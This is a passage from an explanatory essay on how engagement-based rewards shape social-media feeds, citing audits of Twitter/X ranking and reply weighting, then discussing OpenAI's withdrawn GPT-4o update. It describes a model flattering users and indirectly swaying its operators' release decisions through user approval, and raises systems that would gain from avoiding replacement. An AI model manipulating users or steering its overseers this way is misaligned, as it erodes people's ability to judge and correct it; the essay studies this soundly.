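This audit comes close to comparing the two remedies. A chronological feed is an extreme restriction because it leaves the ranking system no choices. By their own ratings, users would lose very little with such a feed and would see better political posts. In Twitter's internal tests, however, people had spent less time on the platform with a chronological feed, so the company would lose more from the restriction than users would.

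To simulate a change of reward, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 posts collected for each user and picked the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. It kept about as much hostility towards that side as before. Ranking posts by what users say they want replaces the reward for provoking them with one for agreeing with them. With so few posts to choose from, the simulation can't show what a full feed of this kind would look like.

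A more recent audit also points to the reward. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among posts from those accounts, however, the algorithm tended to promote values that ran against the user's own, with a correlation of −0.15. Epstein and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested causally, that people often reply to posts they object to and that the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If they are right, X could fix much of the problem by giving replies less weight, without restricting which posts the feed can show.

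Neither audit shows a feed changing people's tastes to make them easier to engage, as the long-horizon recommender did in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. A feed can provoke a reply without making the user easier to provoke later. Milli and colleagues measured feelings straight after each post, and they cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarisation over up to three months.

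### Users who can't switch the system off

None of these products has an unrestricted version to compare it with. To find out how much manipulation a limit prevents, researchers would need the same model, trained on the same reward and used by the same people, with and without the limit. Chatbots and agents with more powers exist, but they usually also differ in their training and tasks.

Most of the people in these studies also had little control over the system. A ChatGPT user can rate an answer or stop using the product, but only OpenAI's staff could withdraw the update. They did so quickly, and OpenAI did not mention any resistance from the model in either of its accounts. We can infer little from this about systems that would gain from staying in service, because OpenAI described nothing in the training that rewarded GPT-4o for avoiding replacement.

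The model did affect its operators' decisions indirectly, because ordinary users' approval outweighed the doubts OpenAI's staff had before the release. The Decoder reports that later in 2025, OpenAI gave its newer model a warmer tone because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness. An approval gate is therefore not independent of a system if the gatekeepers judge the system mainly by how much its users like it, because the system can then influence them without ever sending them a message.
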